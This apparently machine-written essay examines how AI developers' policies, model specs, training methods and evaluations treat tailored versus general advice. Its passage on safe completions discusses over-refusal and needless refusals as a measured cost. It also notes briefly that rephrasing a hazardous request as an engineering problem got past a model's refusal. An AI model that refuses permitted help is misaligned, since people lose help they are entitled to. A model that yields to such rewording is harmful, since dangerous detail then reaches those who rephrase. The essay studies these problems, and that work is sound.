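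Volokh's rule would not restrict Joan's answer. The hazardous procedure would meet the condition about extraordinary harm only if the possible harm was large enough. Disclosing the stranger's city would meet none of the conditions unless the speaker knew that the asker planned a crime, which suggests that a rule about crime is too narrow to protect privacy.

### Whether tailoring matters in itself

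Individualization could be related to harm only because it tends to accompany the other markers. Let *X* stand for everything else relevant about an answer, including its severity, detail, counterfactual impact, intent and consent. Tailoring is merely a stand-in if, for every *X*,

P(harm | tailored, *X*) = P(harm | general, *X*)

On this view, someone who already knew *X* would learn nothing more about the risk from knowing the answer was tailored. The argument about the last obstacle is about actionable detail, and the argument about purpose is about intent. Linder and colleagues don't include tailoring among the five properties they use to grade requests. Nor is it among the eight considerations Anthropic's constitution lists for weighing a possible harm, which include the harm's probability, its breadth, and the vulnerability of the people involved.

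A proxy can be useful if it is easier to observe than the thing it represents. A minimum driving age, for example, uses age as an imperfect proxy for maturity. Similarly, a developer can check whether an answer uses a person's details more easily than it can discover what the user intends. But while a teenager can't change their age, a user can make a question general by rephrasing it, and users with something to hide are the most likely to do so.

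The best reason to treat tailoring as a risk factor in its own right is that it can influence people's choices. Rahman and colleagues found that fitting the arguments to the person changed what people chose, even when the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. If that result holds up, the same bad recommendation will do more damage when a chatbot tailors its arguments. The flood-barrier experiment found no such effect on decisions, so the size of this danger probably depends on the kind of tailoring.

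Some acts are also wrong partly because they single a person out. In *One-to-One Speech vs. One-to-Many Speech, Criminal Harassment Laws, and "Cyberstalking"*, Volokh (2013) recalls that criminal harassment laws usually dealt with unwanted communications *to* a particular person, such as telephone calls. Legislatures and courts have increasingly extended them to speech *about* a person, even when the listeners may be willing. If a man rings Joan every night against her wishes to read her articles about kidney failure, he is harassing her because the calls are both unwanted and aimed at her. A newspaper that printed the same articles would not be harassing her, even if she hated reading them. Lack of consent doesn't fully explain the difference, because she never agreed to the newspaper's choice of subject either.

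The view that individualization is only a stand-in for other risk factors is more convincing for physical danger. An answer about a hazardous procedure is no safer because it also works for everyone else with the same equipment. The case for treating individualization as a risk factor in its own right is stronger for pressure and harassment, where being the target is part of the harm.

Tailoring an answer can also change the speaker's responsibility to the listener without making the answer more dangerous. An adviser who takes on one person's case has a responsibility that the writer of a leaflet doesn't, which is a reason to take more care over the answer and sometimes to say more. For example, a company whose chatbot has just processed a message about Joan's kidneys has less excuse for giving her the six-tablet limit than the NHS has for publishing it.

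## What developers' written rules say about tailored help

AI developers write rules about tailored help in two kinds of document. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with the company's models, including whether they may sell a chatbot that tells kidney patients which painkillers to take. A model specification, or model spec, describes how a model should respond, for example when Joan Pritchard asks that chatbot her question.

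Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish model specs but have little independent guidance on how to write them. Companies draw the line between general knowledge and individualized inference in different places, and a single company may draw it differently in its two documents.

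### OpenAI's clause on licensed advice

OpenAI has restricted tailored advice since at least 2023, when its usage policy barred customers from offering tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. The policy also barred telling people whether they had a particular medical condition. In January 2024, OpenAI replaced these rules with a single clause. It barred people who built products on OpenAI's models from providing tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and users knew about the AI's role and limitations.

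OpenAI revised the policy in January 2025 to clarify what the law prohibits, and another revision took effect on October 29, 2025. The October text, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), merged separate sets of rules into one list for everybody and barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional." The clause no longer required telling users about the AI. "Involvement" is also vaguer than "review." It clearly covers a doctor who approves every answer, but it arguably also covers one who checked the chatbot's instructions once before launch.

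The merger left it unclear whom the clause applied to. The list began "you cannot use our services for," and "you" now included people chatting with ChatGPT. A user who asked ChatGPT whether she could take ibuprofen was receiving advice rather than providing it, so the sensible reading is that she broke no rule. But the clause didn't specify who had to be providing the advice, so read literally, it could also cover a user who had ChatGPT provide medical advice to her.

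The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, applies the restriction to customers who build or offer AI tools for other people. Those tools may not give "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, so the firm that sells the painkiller chatbot needs one. Joan can ask about her own knee, and a carer can ask on her behalf, because neither has built or offered a tool.

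OpenAI announced this version on October 21, 2026. Its changelog entry mentions model training, teenagers, high-stakes uses and national security, but not licensed advice. Still, the clause most likely changed in this version, because the changelog lists no other revision after October 2025.

The new version also forbids customers to "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorization." If Emilie, the chatbot in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, had been built on an OpenAI model, its description as a "Doctor of psychiatry" would have broken this rule before it gave any advice.

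Neither version restricts OpenAI's own products. If Upsolve built a chatbot on an OpenAI model to tell people with debts which boxes to tick on New York's form, it would need to involve a lawyer. A defendant who asked ChatGPT the same questions would break no rule, even if both chatbots gave the same answer. This difference can be defended, because a firm that advertises help with debt lawsuits invites people to rely on it, and a general chatbot does so less directly. But the clause applies to the firm whether or not its users rely on the answers more than ChatGPT's users do.

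The clause's scope also depends on local law because it covers only advice that "requires a license." In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice on most subjects, so the clause could bar Upsolve's chatbot in New York but allow a similar one in London, even though a wrong answer would do a defendant there no less harm.

### The confusion of November 2025

The October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had been public for weeks before most people noticed it. A copy printed on October 3 already gave the later effective date. Once the policy took effect, the betting platform Kalshi incorrectly posted that ChatGPT would "no longer provide health or legal advice." In the legal press, Kang (2025) made a similar mistake. *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* reported that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide "any legal or medical advice," omitting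 the word "tailored" and the exception for licensed professionals.

Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that the claims were "not true," according to techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*. He added that the restriction was not new and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand legal and health information. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI clears the air* quotes the statement that "model behavior remains unchanged."

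The archives support him on the main point. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes screenshots from March 2025 that already contained the restriction. OpenAI still had separate rules then for general use, for building products and for its API, the service through which developers connect their software to its models. Merging these rules wasn't trivial, because it extended a rule for builders to everyone, but it gave nobody a reason to expect different answers from ChatGPT.

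Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported two weeks later that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked, though some lawyers had celebrated a ban. It interpreted the policy as a way to protect OpenAI from liability. That explains why OpenAI would forbid customers to provide advice that ChatGPT still gave. A liability motive doesn't rule out a concern for safety, since a firm that has to pay for bad advice has a reason to involve a professional.

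Some advice to businesses was stricter than the clause, which covered only tailored advice that required a licence. In *OpenAI updates usage policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson told organizations to require oversight by a licensed professional for "all professional recommendations." A hospital that followed this advice might send a general leaflet about NSAIDs to a doctor for approval, which would take up the doctor's time without making Joan safer.

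### Detailed steps and dangerous activities

OpenAI's rules for its models are in a separate document, which *Introducing the Model Spec* first presented in 2024 and the company has revised several times since. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated October 27, gives every rule a level of authority. Customers and users cannot override a "root" rule, but they can change rules that OpenAI has set as defaults.

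Under one of the fixed rules, the model may give general, neutral facts about activities that could seriously harm people, but not detailed, actionable steps for carrying them out. A user who asks for the steps and mentions a school project should still get only the facts, because anyone can claim a harmless purpose.

This rule depends on how detailed an answer is rather than whether it is tailored, so it forbids a complete recipe for a weapon, which a rule against tailored answers would allow. The rule is harder to apply to a short answer for someone who is stuck. If an expert has completed nine of ten steps and asks why the tenth keeps failing, the model could solve the problem with one sentence that names a temperature. That sentence doesn't resemble step-by-step instructions, but it could help the expert more than the whole recipe would help a novice. The model would have to consider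 what the expert had already done when deciding whether the answer was "actionable".

OpenAI also changed what a model should do when it can't comply in full. In April 2025, it described harmful requests as calling for "refusal or extra caution" (OpenAI, 2025). By October, the phrase was "refusal or safe completion." In a safe completion, the model answers as much of the request as it safely can, so a user who asks how to make a poison might learn how it affects the body and how to treat it. The model then offers general knowledge in place of the tailored or detailed answer.

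### A father of two who asks for persuasion

The 2025 Model Spec also separates political messages by audience. The model may write persuasive political content for a broad or unspecified audience, even if it takes a side, but may not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group to manipulate their views. So the model could write an advertisement for the new regional hospital, but not one designed to win over Joan by mentioning her kidneys.

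In a less obvious example, a father of two who is worried about crime asks the model to convince him to support a candidate. The model should decline to build an appeal around his children and his fears, and instead offer general information about the candidate's platform.

The father is the target of the message, but he also requested it, supplied the facts, and is its only reader. Almost everything that makes microtargeting objectionable is missing, since nobody has secretly collected data about him or hidden the message's purpose, and he can stop reading at any time. A rule that gave weight to consent would let the model answer.

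The best defence of the rule is that the model can't tell who is asking. A campaign worker could send the same message and paste the reply into a leaflet for fathers in high-crime districts. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 users who send the same message, and here the best policy depends on how many of them are campaign workers. Nobody seems to have measured that share, but most people who write in the first person about their own vote are probably telling the truth.

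The refusal also prevents less persuasion than one might expect. In the large British study, personalization changed opinions far less than an instruction to emphasize facts and evidence did. Giving the father 25 facts about the candidate's record on crime may persuade him almost as much as the appeal the model declined to write. He can also ask what the candidate would do about crime and schools without mentioning his children, then apply the answer to himself.

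The rule also doesn't stop the model from discussing a user's own political beliefs. If the father explained why he opposed the candidate and asked what was wrong with his reasons, the model could address them one by one. That reply would depend on details about him as much as the forbidden appeal would, but it would respond to his arguments without bringing in his family. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, though the words "specific individuals" don't mark it very clearly.

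### Private information about individuals

The Model Spec's privacy rule depends on who the information is about. The model should not provide private or sensitive information about a person, even if it is available somewhere online. The model may give an official's office phone number but not their home number. The rule also forbids the model from helping anyone aggregate personal information or monitor people without authorization.

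The ban on aggregation covers much of what makes deanonymization possible. A rule limited to secrets would not have protected the student whose two harmless posts together identified her.

A single inference is harder to classify. When the model infers the commuter's city from the mention of a hook turn, it applies general knowledge about Melbourne to one public comment, without retrieving a private record or combining several sources. Whether it should name the city depends on whether an inferred fact counts as private information before anyone has confirmed it. The EU's Court of Justice has answered a similar question about sensitive data with a fairly clear yes.

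OpenAI's usage policy is more explicit about inference. It bars customers from evaluating or classifying individuals based on their behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including "inferring sensitive attributes." Two nearby clauses closely follow the EU AI Act's bans on inferring emotions at work or school and on predicting crime solely from a profile. But the policy's ban on inferring sensitive attributes isn't limited to biometric data, so it covers someone who pastes a stranger's forum posts into a chatbot and asks whether the writer is gay. The Act's bans don't cover that case.

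The wording may be too broad. The policy forbids using someone's likeness or a facial recognition database without consent, but the clause on sensitive attributes has no exception for consent. Read literally, it would stop a pharmacy from building an app that protects willing customers by inferring kidney disease from their purchases and warning them about ibuprofen.

### Information without regulated advice

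From its early versions, the Model Spec also covered legal, medical and financial questions. The model was to give information without giving regulated advice, which meant explaining the facts, setting out options, being open about what it couldn't verify and suggesting a professional where appropriate. Developers could override this default, so a hospital with its own doctors could ask for more direct answers.

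The rule's example calls for help tailored to the user, even though its wording seems to limit the model to general information. In the example, a user with a history of back trouble describes pain that gets worse when sitting and some tingling in the legs. OpenAI wanted the model to discuss what might cause that pattern and what might help, and treated a reply that only recommended seeing a doctor as a failure.

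The rule would let the model tell Joan that kidney specialists advise people with her condition to avoid NSAIDs, and that a pharmacist can check the rest of her medicines. It might not let the model tell her outright to skip the ibuprofen. For Joan the two answers are almost interchangeable, but the more careful one shows her which facts the conclusion depends on, so she might notice that she forgot to mention another medicine. A model may also fail to follow a written rule. According to *SpecEval* (2025), "significant gaps remain" between developers' published specifications and how their models behave.

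OpenAI released the latest Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is based on five values: doing what people actually intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care.

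The rule on regulated advice probably survives in some form, but its wording or weight may have changed. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and adjusted some defaults. The rule was a default, not part of the style guidance. The value of care includes following relevant professional norms, which could serve some of the same purpose as the rule, but less precisely, because those norms require a doctor both to be cautious about diagnosing a stranger and to warn a stranger who is about to take the wrong drug.

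The revision gives details about the individual user a larger role, with a new section that explains how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarized this section as telling the model to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or revealing private information. Comparing the old and new texts, he also found that the description of root rules now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information and less on physical harm, a change he considers bad.

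Other changes are relevant to the father of two. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It may point out considerations that a user might regret overlooking. But according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made." A model that knows a great deal about the father could predict his decision quite accurately, but under this rule it should not act on that prediction.

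The red lines at the top of the document have not changed. In the October 2025 text, they commit OpenAI not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. This wording covers messages that can do damage because they fit one reader or because they reach many people.

Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The example of the father of two is a hard case, though, whether or not one agrees with the answer.

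### Anthropic's list of considerations

Anthropic relies less on separate rules. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions in its constitution, it asks Claude to weigh the possible harm of an answer against its benefits. The factors include how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they have consented to the risk, and how much difference Claude's help would make. Claude may also refuse a request it would otherwise help with if the user states a harmful purpose.

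According to the constitution, Claude can be especially useful by giving frank advice that fits a person's situation, instead of cautious advice driven by fear of being sued. Joan's question is easy under this approach because a warning about ibuprofen is unlikely to hurt her, she is asking about her own body, and the general answer would be worse.

Weighing also handles the expert stuck on the tenth step more naturally. The possible harm is grave and the counterfactual impact is high, so it doesn't matter that the answer is short. But weighing is less predictable, because two people can agree on every consideration and still disagree about the total. A customer who wants to know in advance what Claude will do about the father of two gets less guidance than from OpenAI's example.

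Anthropic's usage policy is closer to the licensing laws. The version that took effect in September 2025 sets extra requirements for customers who use Claude for advice or decisions in high-risk fields, including law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing. When the output affects individuals, a qualified professional must review it before it reaches them, and the customer must disclose the use of AI. These requirements apply to consumer products but not to dealings between businesses. General wellness advice, such as tips on sleep or exercise, is exempt.

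This policy is stricter than OpenAI's. It requires review before the answer goes out, while OpenAI requires appropriate involvement, and it covers fields such as housing, where advice often needs no licence. It also makes a live chatbot for kidney patients almost impossible to run, since a pharmacist would have to read each reply before Joan saw it.

In the same revision, Anthropic made its political rules depend more on targeting. It had previously barred campaign and lobbying content in general. The new version allowed ordinary political content but still forbade deceptive uses and the targeting of voters.

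### Google's and Meta's rules

Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI bars users from making misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health, finance and law in order to deceive. It also bars automated decisions made without human supervision in high-risk fields when they seriously harm someone's rights. Under this policy a chatbot could give Joan a personal answer as long as it didn't pose as a doctor.

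Google's terms for developers using the Gemini API have been much stricter about medicine. In 2025 they barred using the service in clinical practice, to provide medical advice, or in any way that requires clearance from a medical device regulator. The ban applies by subject, with no exception for products whose answers a doctor checks.

Meta has publicly released the weights of its Llama models, so it can't monitor most conversations and has to rely on the licence. The acceptable use policy for Llama 4 forbids the unlicensed practice of any profession, including law, medicine and finance. This relies on the law's distinction between information and advice without restating it. The policy also forbids collecting, disclosing or *inferring* private or sensitive information about individuals without the legal right to do so. Because this clause names inference and allows it where the law does,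 it avoids the difficulty with OpenAI's clause, and the pharmacy could build its app with the customer's consent. But a stalker who has downloaded the model can ignore the policy, and Meta would probably never find out.

### Where one company's rules pull apart

OpenAI's two documents differ most clearly on politics. The usage policy bars all political campaigning and lobbying, so the hospital campaign may not use ChatGPT even to write the advertisement about waiting times that everybody sees. The 2025 Model Spec lets the model write persuasive content for a broad audience. A campaign worker who asks for a general leaflet could therefore break the usage policy even though the Model Spec allows the model to write it. The father of two isn't campaigning, so he complies with the usage policy, but under the Model Spec the model should turn down his request.

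The documents can conflict in this way because the company can find out that an account belongs to a campaign and close it, while the model usually receives only a request for a leaflet. It makes sense to judge customers by their purpose and answers by their content, but people who read one document may draw the wrong conclusion about the other, as they did in November 2025.

The usage policy requires different safeguards for giving advice and taking action. Tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence must involve a licensed professional. Under the version now in force, automating a high-stakes action, such as submitting a legal document, needs only "human review," and the policy doesn't require the reviewer to have a licence. A service that files a court form after the defendant has looked it over might meet that requirement. If the service also told the defendant which defences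 to tick, it would need a lawyer, even though filing the wrong form can do more damage than receiving a bad suggestion.

Anthropic's constitution and usage policy differ on medical advice. The constitution encourages Claude to give Joan a frank answer that accounts for her kidney function, and she can get one by asking Claude directly. If her pharmacy builds its own chatbot on Claude, the usage policy requires a professional to review the answer before she receives it. The stricter rule therefore applies to the pharmacy's chatbot, even though the pharmacy probably knows more about her medicines than Claude does.

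### What each rule tests

The table groups the main rules by what a customer or a model must check, and shows whether giving only general information is enough to comply.

| Rule | What it tests | Is general information enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy: licensed advice (2026) | The deployer, and whether the advice is for others | Yes |
| OpenAI's usage policy: political campaigning | The topic and purpose | No |
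| OpenAI's usage policy: sensitive attributes | The target: the person the inference is about | Yes |
| Model Spec (2025): dangerous activities | The topic and the detail | Only without actionable steps |
| Model Spec (2025): political manipulation | The target: a person or group | Yes |
| Model Spec (2025): private information | The target: the person the information is about | Yes |
| Model Spec (2025): regulated advice | The topic, and whether the answer informs or advises | Yes |
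| Anthropic's constitution | Several considerations, including severity and counterfactual impact | Not if the possible harm is grave |
| Anthropic's usage policy: high-risk uses (2025) | The topic, the recipient and the deployer's safeguards | Usually |
| Google's Gemini API terms: medicine (2025) | The topic and the deployer | Probably, outside clinical practice |
| Meta's Llama 4 policy: professional practice | The deployer's licence | Usually, depending on local law |

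## How a model can be trained and tested to apply the distinction

A written rule about tailored help changes a model's behaviour only if someone can tell whether an answer follows it. In training, a grader makes that judgment, and it may be a person or another model. A grader that marked down every individualized answer would penalize the warning Joan Pritchard needs about her kidneys, so graders need more exact questions to judge answers by.

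### Five questions for a grader

A grader could ask whose particulars an answer uses, how specific its conclusion is, whom it affects, whether they agreed, and how bad an error would be. Suppose a user asks about kidney disease at one of three levels of tailoring:

- **A class:** what do people with kidney disease tend to mention online?
- **An unnamed woman:** she is in her sixties, has swollen ankles and has started looking for low-potassium recipes. What might be wrong with her?
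- **Joan:** here are Joan Pritchard's posts from the past year. Does she have kidney disease?

| Question | A class | An unnamed woman | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose particulars? | Nobody's | A woman's, possibly the user's own | Joan's |
| How specific is the conclusion? | It describes kidney patients in general | It lists a few likely causes | It gives a yes or no about one person |
| Whom does it affect? | Nobody in particular | The woman, whoever she is | Joan |
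| Did they agree? | Nobody needs to | Unknown | Only if Joan is the user |
| How bad would an error be? | Usually minor | Serious if she puts off seeing a doctor | Serious if someone acts on a false belief about her |

Adding the answers into one tailoring score would be a mistake. If Joan pastes in her own posts, the particulars and the conclusion are as individual as when a neighbour pastes them in, but she has agreed and a good model should help her. The grader should also ask how much harm a correct answer could do, as well as a wrong one, because a wrong answer to the neighbour might start a false rumour, but a right one would expose Joan's illness.

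The unnamed woman is the hardest case because she could be the user, the user's mother or a stranger. The model could ask who she is. It could also list the usual causes and explain which symptoms need prompt attention. That answer would help her if she is the user and would reveal little about her if she isn't.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

Developers have traditionally trained models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result can depend on wording. OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

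OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is to train models to give safe completions. In the first stage, the model learns from examples that another model wrote after receiving the relevant rules. It learns to choose among answering in full, giving high-level guidance without operational detail, and declining with a brief reason while offering an alternative.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each answer to a safety-related request earns

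reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy gets 1 for safety, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline answer gets a score in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by refusing with a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

Suppose someone asks for help with a hazardous laboratory procedure. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

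| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed troubleshooting | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial troubleshooting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A general explanation and a referral to a safety officer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Training would favour the general explanation. The formula multiplies the scores, so a response with a safety score of zero gets zero overall, however helpful it is.

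The formula doesn't penalize tailoring itself. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing rules out "targeted support," but Joan isn't planning a crime, so a warning that accounts for her kidneys could score higher for helpfulness than the six-tablet limit and lose nothing for safety. But the safety score measures compliance with the content policy, not medical accuracy, so it might not catch a dangerous dose. Intent also matters, so if a user writes that he wants to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information the policy would otherwise allow.

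Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. But these models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, safe completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent. They made little difference on malicious prompts, apart from a small decline in safety on those about illegal activity.

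Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, using their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy. The shares in the last column don't add up to 100% because some comparisons were ties.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
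| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The method seems to improve helpfulness more than safety. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the matched models were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Unsafe answers to these prompts were also less serious, with graders rating 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. None of these tests measured tailoring separately, so the results don't show whether the model withheld details because they fitted the user's project or because they were dangerous for anyone to have.

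Later results are mixed but mostly favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits safe completions with making the fast version of GPT-5 significantly safer than GPT-4o on requests about illegal activity. The same model did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mostly shows results similar to the previous model's.

By September 2026, "safe completion rate" was the main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It counts responses and actions that OpenAI's policies don't forbid. A bare refusal would apparently count, so the company measures needless refusals separately, and it found fewer in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

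### Testing inferences about people

Developers have tested more directly whether models draw conclusions about individuals. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) divides inferences from a speaker's voice into two kinds. An *ungrounded inference* is one that nobody could make from the audio alone, such as how intelligent or religious the speaker is, and the model should refuse to make it. *Sensitive trait attribution* means naming a trait that audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality, and the model should hedge, for example by saying that the speaker sounds British.

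Training raised the share of correct responses from 60% to 84%. That figure combines requests the model should refuse with requests it should answer, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were guesses about religion or refusals to describe an accent. The speaker identification tests are more informative because they score the two separately. The model correctly refused to identify a voice 98% of the time, up from 83%, and correctly answered permitted questions, such as who said a famous line, 83% of the time, up from 70%.

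OpenAI later ran similar tests with photographs, using questions such as "who is more dangerous?" According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), o3 correctly refused to make ungrounded inferences 99% of the time, and 92% of the time when the prompts were designed to get round its training. The smaller o4-mini scored 95% and 81%.

These tests check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which is close to Thomson's question about the red taxi, so they protect people from stereotyping better than from exposure. A model that infers that a commuter is in Melbourne because she mentioned a hook turn has good evidence, and hedging would do little to protect her.

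Newer tests of voice models are less specific. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the main model scored 0.97 on difficult synthetic prompts about personal data, up from 0.90 for its predecessor. Both models scored 0.96 on prompts from real users. Testers also tried to get the main model to identify speakers and their sensitive traits, but the card includes no separate score for ungrounded inference.

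Outside researchers have filled some of the gap. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse to infer five sensitive attributes from voice clips played without any context. Even an accurate, well-founded inference counts as a failure, so the benchmark comes closer to protecting people from exposure than OpenAI's tests of ungrounded inference do.

*HearSay Benchmark* (2026) measures accuracy and refusals separately across 13 audio models. It also records what each model guesses when the audio is empty, which helps distinguish a real inference from a habitual guess. Habitual guesses may be common, since *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) found that models often gave the same few answers when estimating traits from audio. The models were also less accurate with audio than with images, and their accuracy differed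 more between groups of people.

*CSR-Bench* (2026) covers judgments from appearance, including whether somebody looks trustworthy or suitable for a job. A model can pass a test of one kind of request and fail a closely related one. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), two models consistently refused to say whether a person in a photograph was gay or straight, but agreed to alter photographs to make people look "gay" or "straight," which relies on the same stereotypes.

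### A classifier and a million requests

Developers also use classifiers, separate models that flag harmful requests or answers. Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

correct flags = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false flags = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

share of flags that are correct = 95 / 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

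Only about one flagged request in 54 is harmful, for the same reason that most of the insurer's flagged customers had healthy kidneys. Real rates of harm vary by category. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy without other safeguards, though it calls the method experimental. That estimate covers the model's outputs, not users' requests, but if requests were harmful at the same rate, 560 in a million, about nine in ten of this classifier's flags would still be false.

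The classifier would probably flag ordinary personal questions more often than other harmless requests, because they mention ages, medicines, names and places, as harmful tailored requests often do. Suppose 50,000 of the million are ordinary questions about health and the classifier flags 5% of them. They would account for 2,500 of the 5,000 false flags. Someone who asked one such question a week could expect two or three false flags a year, even though the developer could truthfully report an overall rate of 0.5%.

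If every flag blocked an answer, about 5,000 people would get no help. Giving them general information instead could also cause harm, since the six-tablet limit could hurt Joan.

Adding a slower second check would work better. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and cleared 98% of the false ones, about 86 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain, but about 14 harmful requests would get through instead of five. These figures hold only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, an optimistic assumption if personal details mislead both.

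### When a model remembers the user

If Joan told ChatGPT in March that she has kidney disease and it stored that fact, she can ask in November whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee and get an answer tailored to her, even though the question looks general. A grader that sees only the November message can't tell whether the model used her history, guessed or gave a generally cautious answer.

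OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation." In it, OpenAI treated memory as part of the product rather than part of the model the Spec describes, although the October revision added guidance on using past conversations.

A fair test would have to include the model's memory. Researchers could ask the model the same question with an empty memory, with a record of Joan's kidney disease, and with a record of a question she once asked about her husband's diabetes. A good model would take her kidney disease into account without treating her as diabetic.

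A model may have the relevant detail about a user and still not use it. In one *VoxSafeBench* test, a child asks aloud how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Leading models could usually identify cues such as a child's voice when researchers asked directly, and they responded appropriately when the text stated that the speaker was a child. When only the voice revealed the speaker's age, they often answered as they would an adult, even though researchers had reminded them that a speaker's identity might matter.

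### When a conversation becomes specific gradually

A conversation can move from general knowledge to one person's case even when no single message does, so the grader has to judge the answers as a whole. OpenAI tests for this with conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. It also uses a safeguard called "safety context," which combines warning signs from separate conversations. GPT-6 Astra improved on all of these tests.

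Long conversations are usually scored message by message, which can hide the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports the share of a model's messages that comply with policy in simulated conversations. On self-harm, this share fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the new model with users. A conversation with one dangerous reply out of 20 would score 95% on this measure, and a conversation that was unacceptable as a whole could score 100% if each reply was acceptable by itself.

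Screening every message has its own cost. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless conversation of 40 messages is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

The errors would affect the same people repeatedly, because a person who keeps mentioning the same illness or medicine gives the classifier the same reason to react each time. People managing a chronic disease naturally ask more specific questions over time, so a rule that treated growing detail as suspicious would affect them heavily.

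### When graders disagree

Graders may also disagree about what counts as tailored. "People with kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen tablets" is a general statement, but one grader might call it tailored if the model chose it because Joan has kidney disease. Another might look only at the wording and call it general.

Published evaluations include little data on how often reviewers agree about whether an answer is tailored. Yuan and colleagues had three to five people review each comparison but don't report how often they agreed, and they call a user's intent "relatively subjective." For GPT-5, OpenAI had people check an automated grader's decisions about factual claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When researchers examined the disagreements, they found that the grader had tended to catch more errors than the people had. It is usually easier to settle whether a claim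 is true than whether an answer is tailored, so agreement on tailoring could well be lower.

Raw agreement can also be misleading when one label is much more common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each label 90% of answers "general" and agree on 85% of all answers. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

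Asking the five questions separately would at least show where graders disagree. They might agree about whose particulars an answer uses but not about how bad an error would be, and the developer could then clarify only that question. Graders who agree can still make the same mistake. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate speech, down from 0.943, until OpenAI found that the graders had marked it down for translating hateful text, which its policy allows.

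### Access for verified professionals

A developer could avoid some of these judgments by checking who the user is. For example, it could confirm a virologist's identity and employer, then let her discuss her own experiments in more detail than the public can. The FDA's exemption for clinicians' software also depends partly on who the user is.

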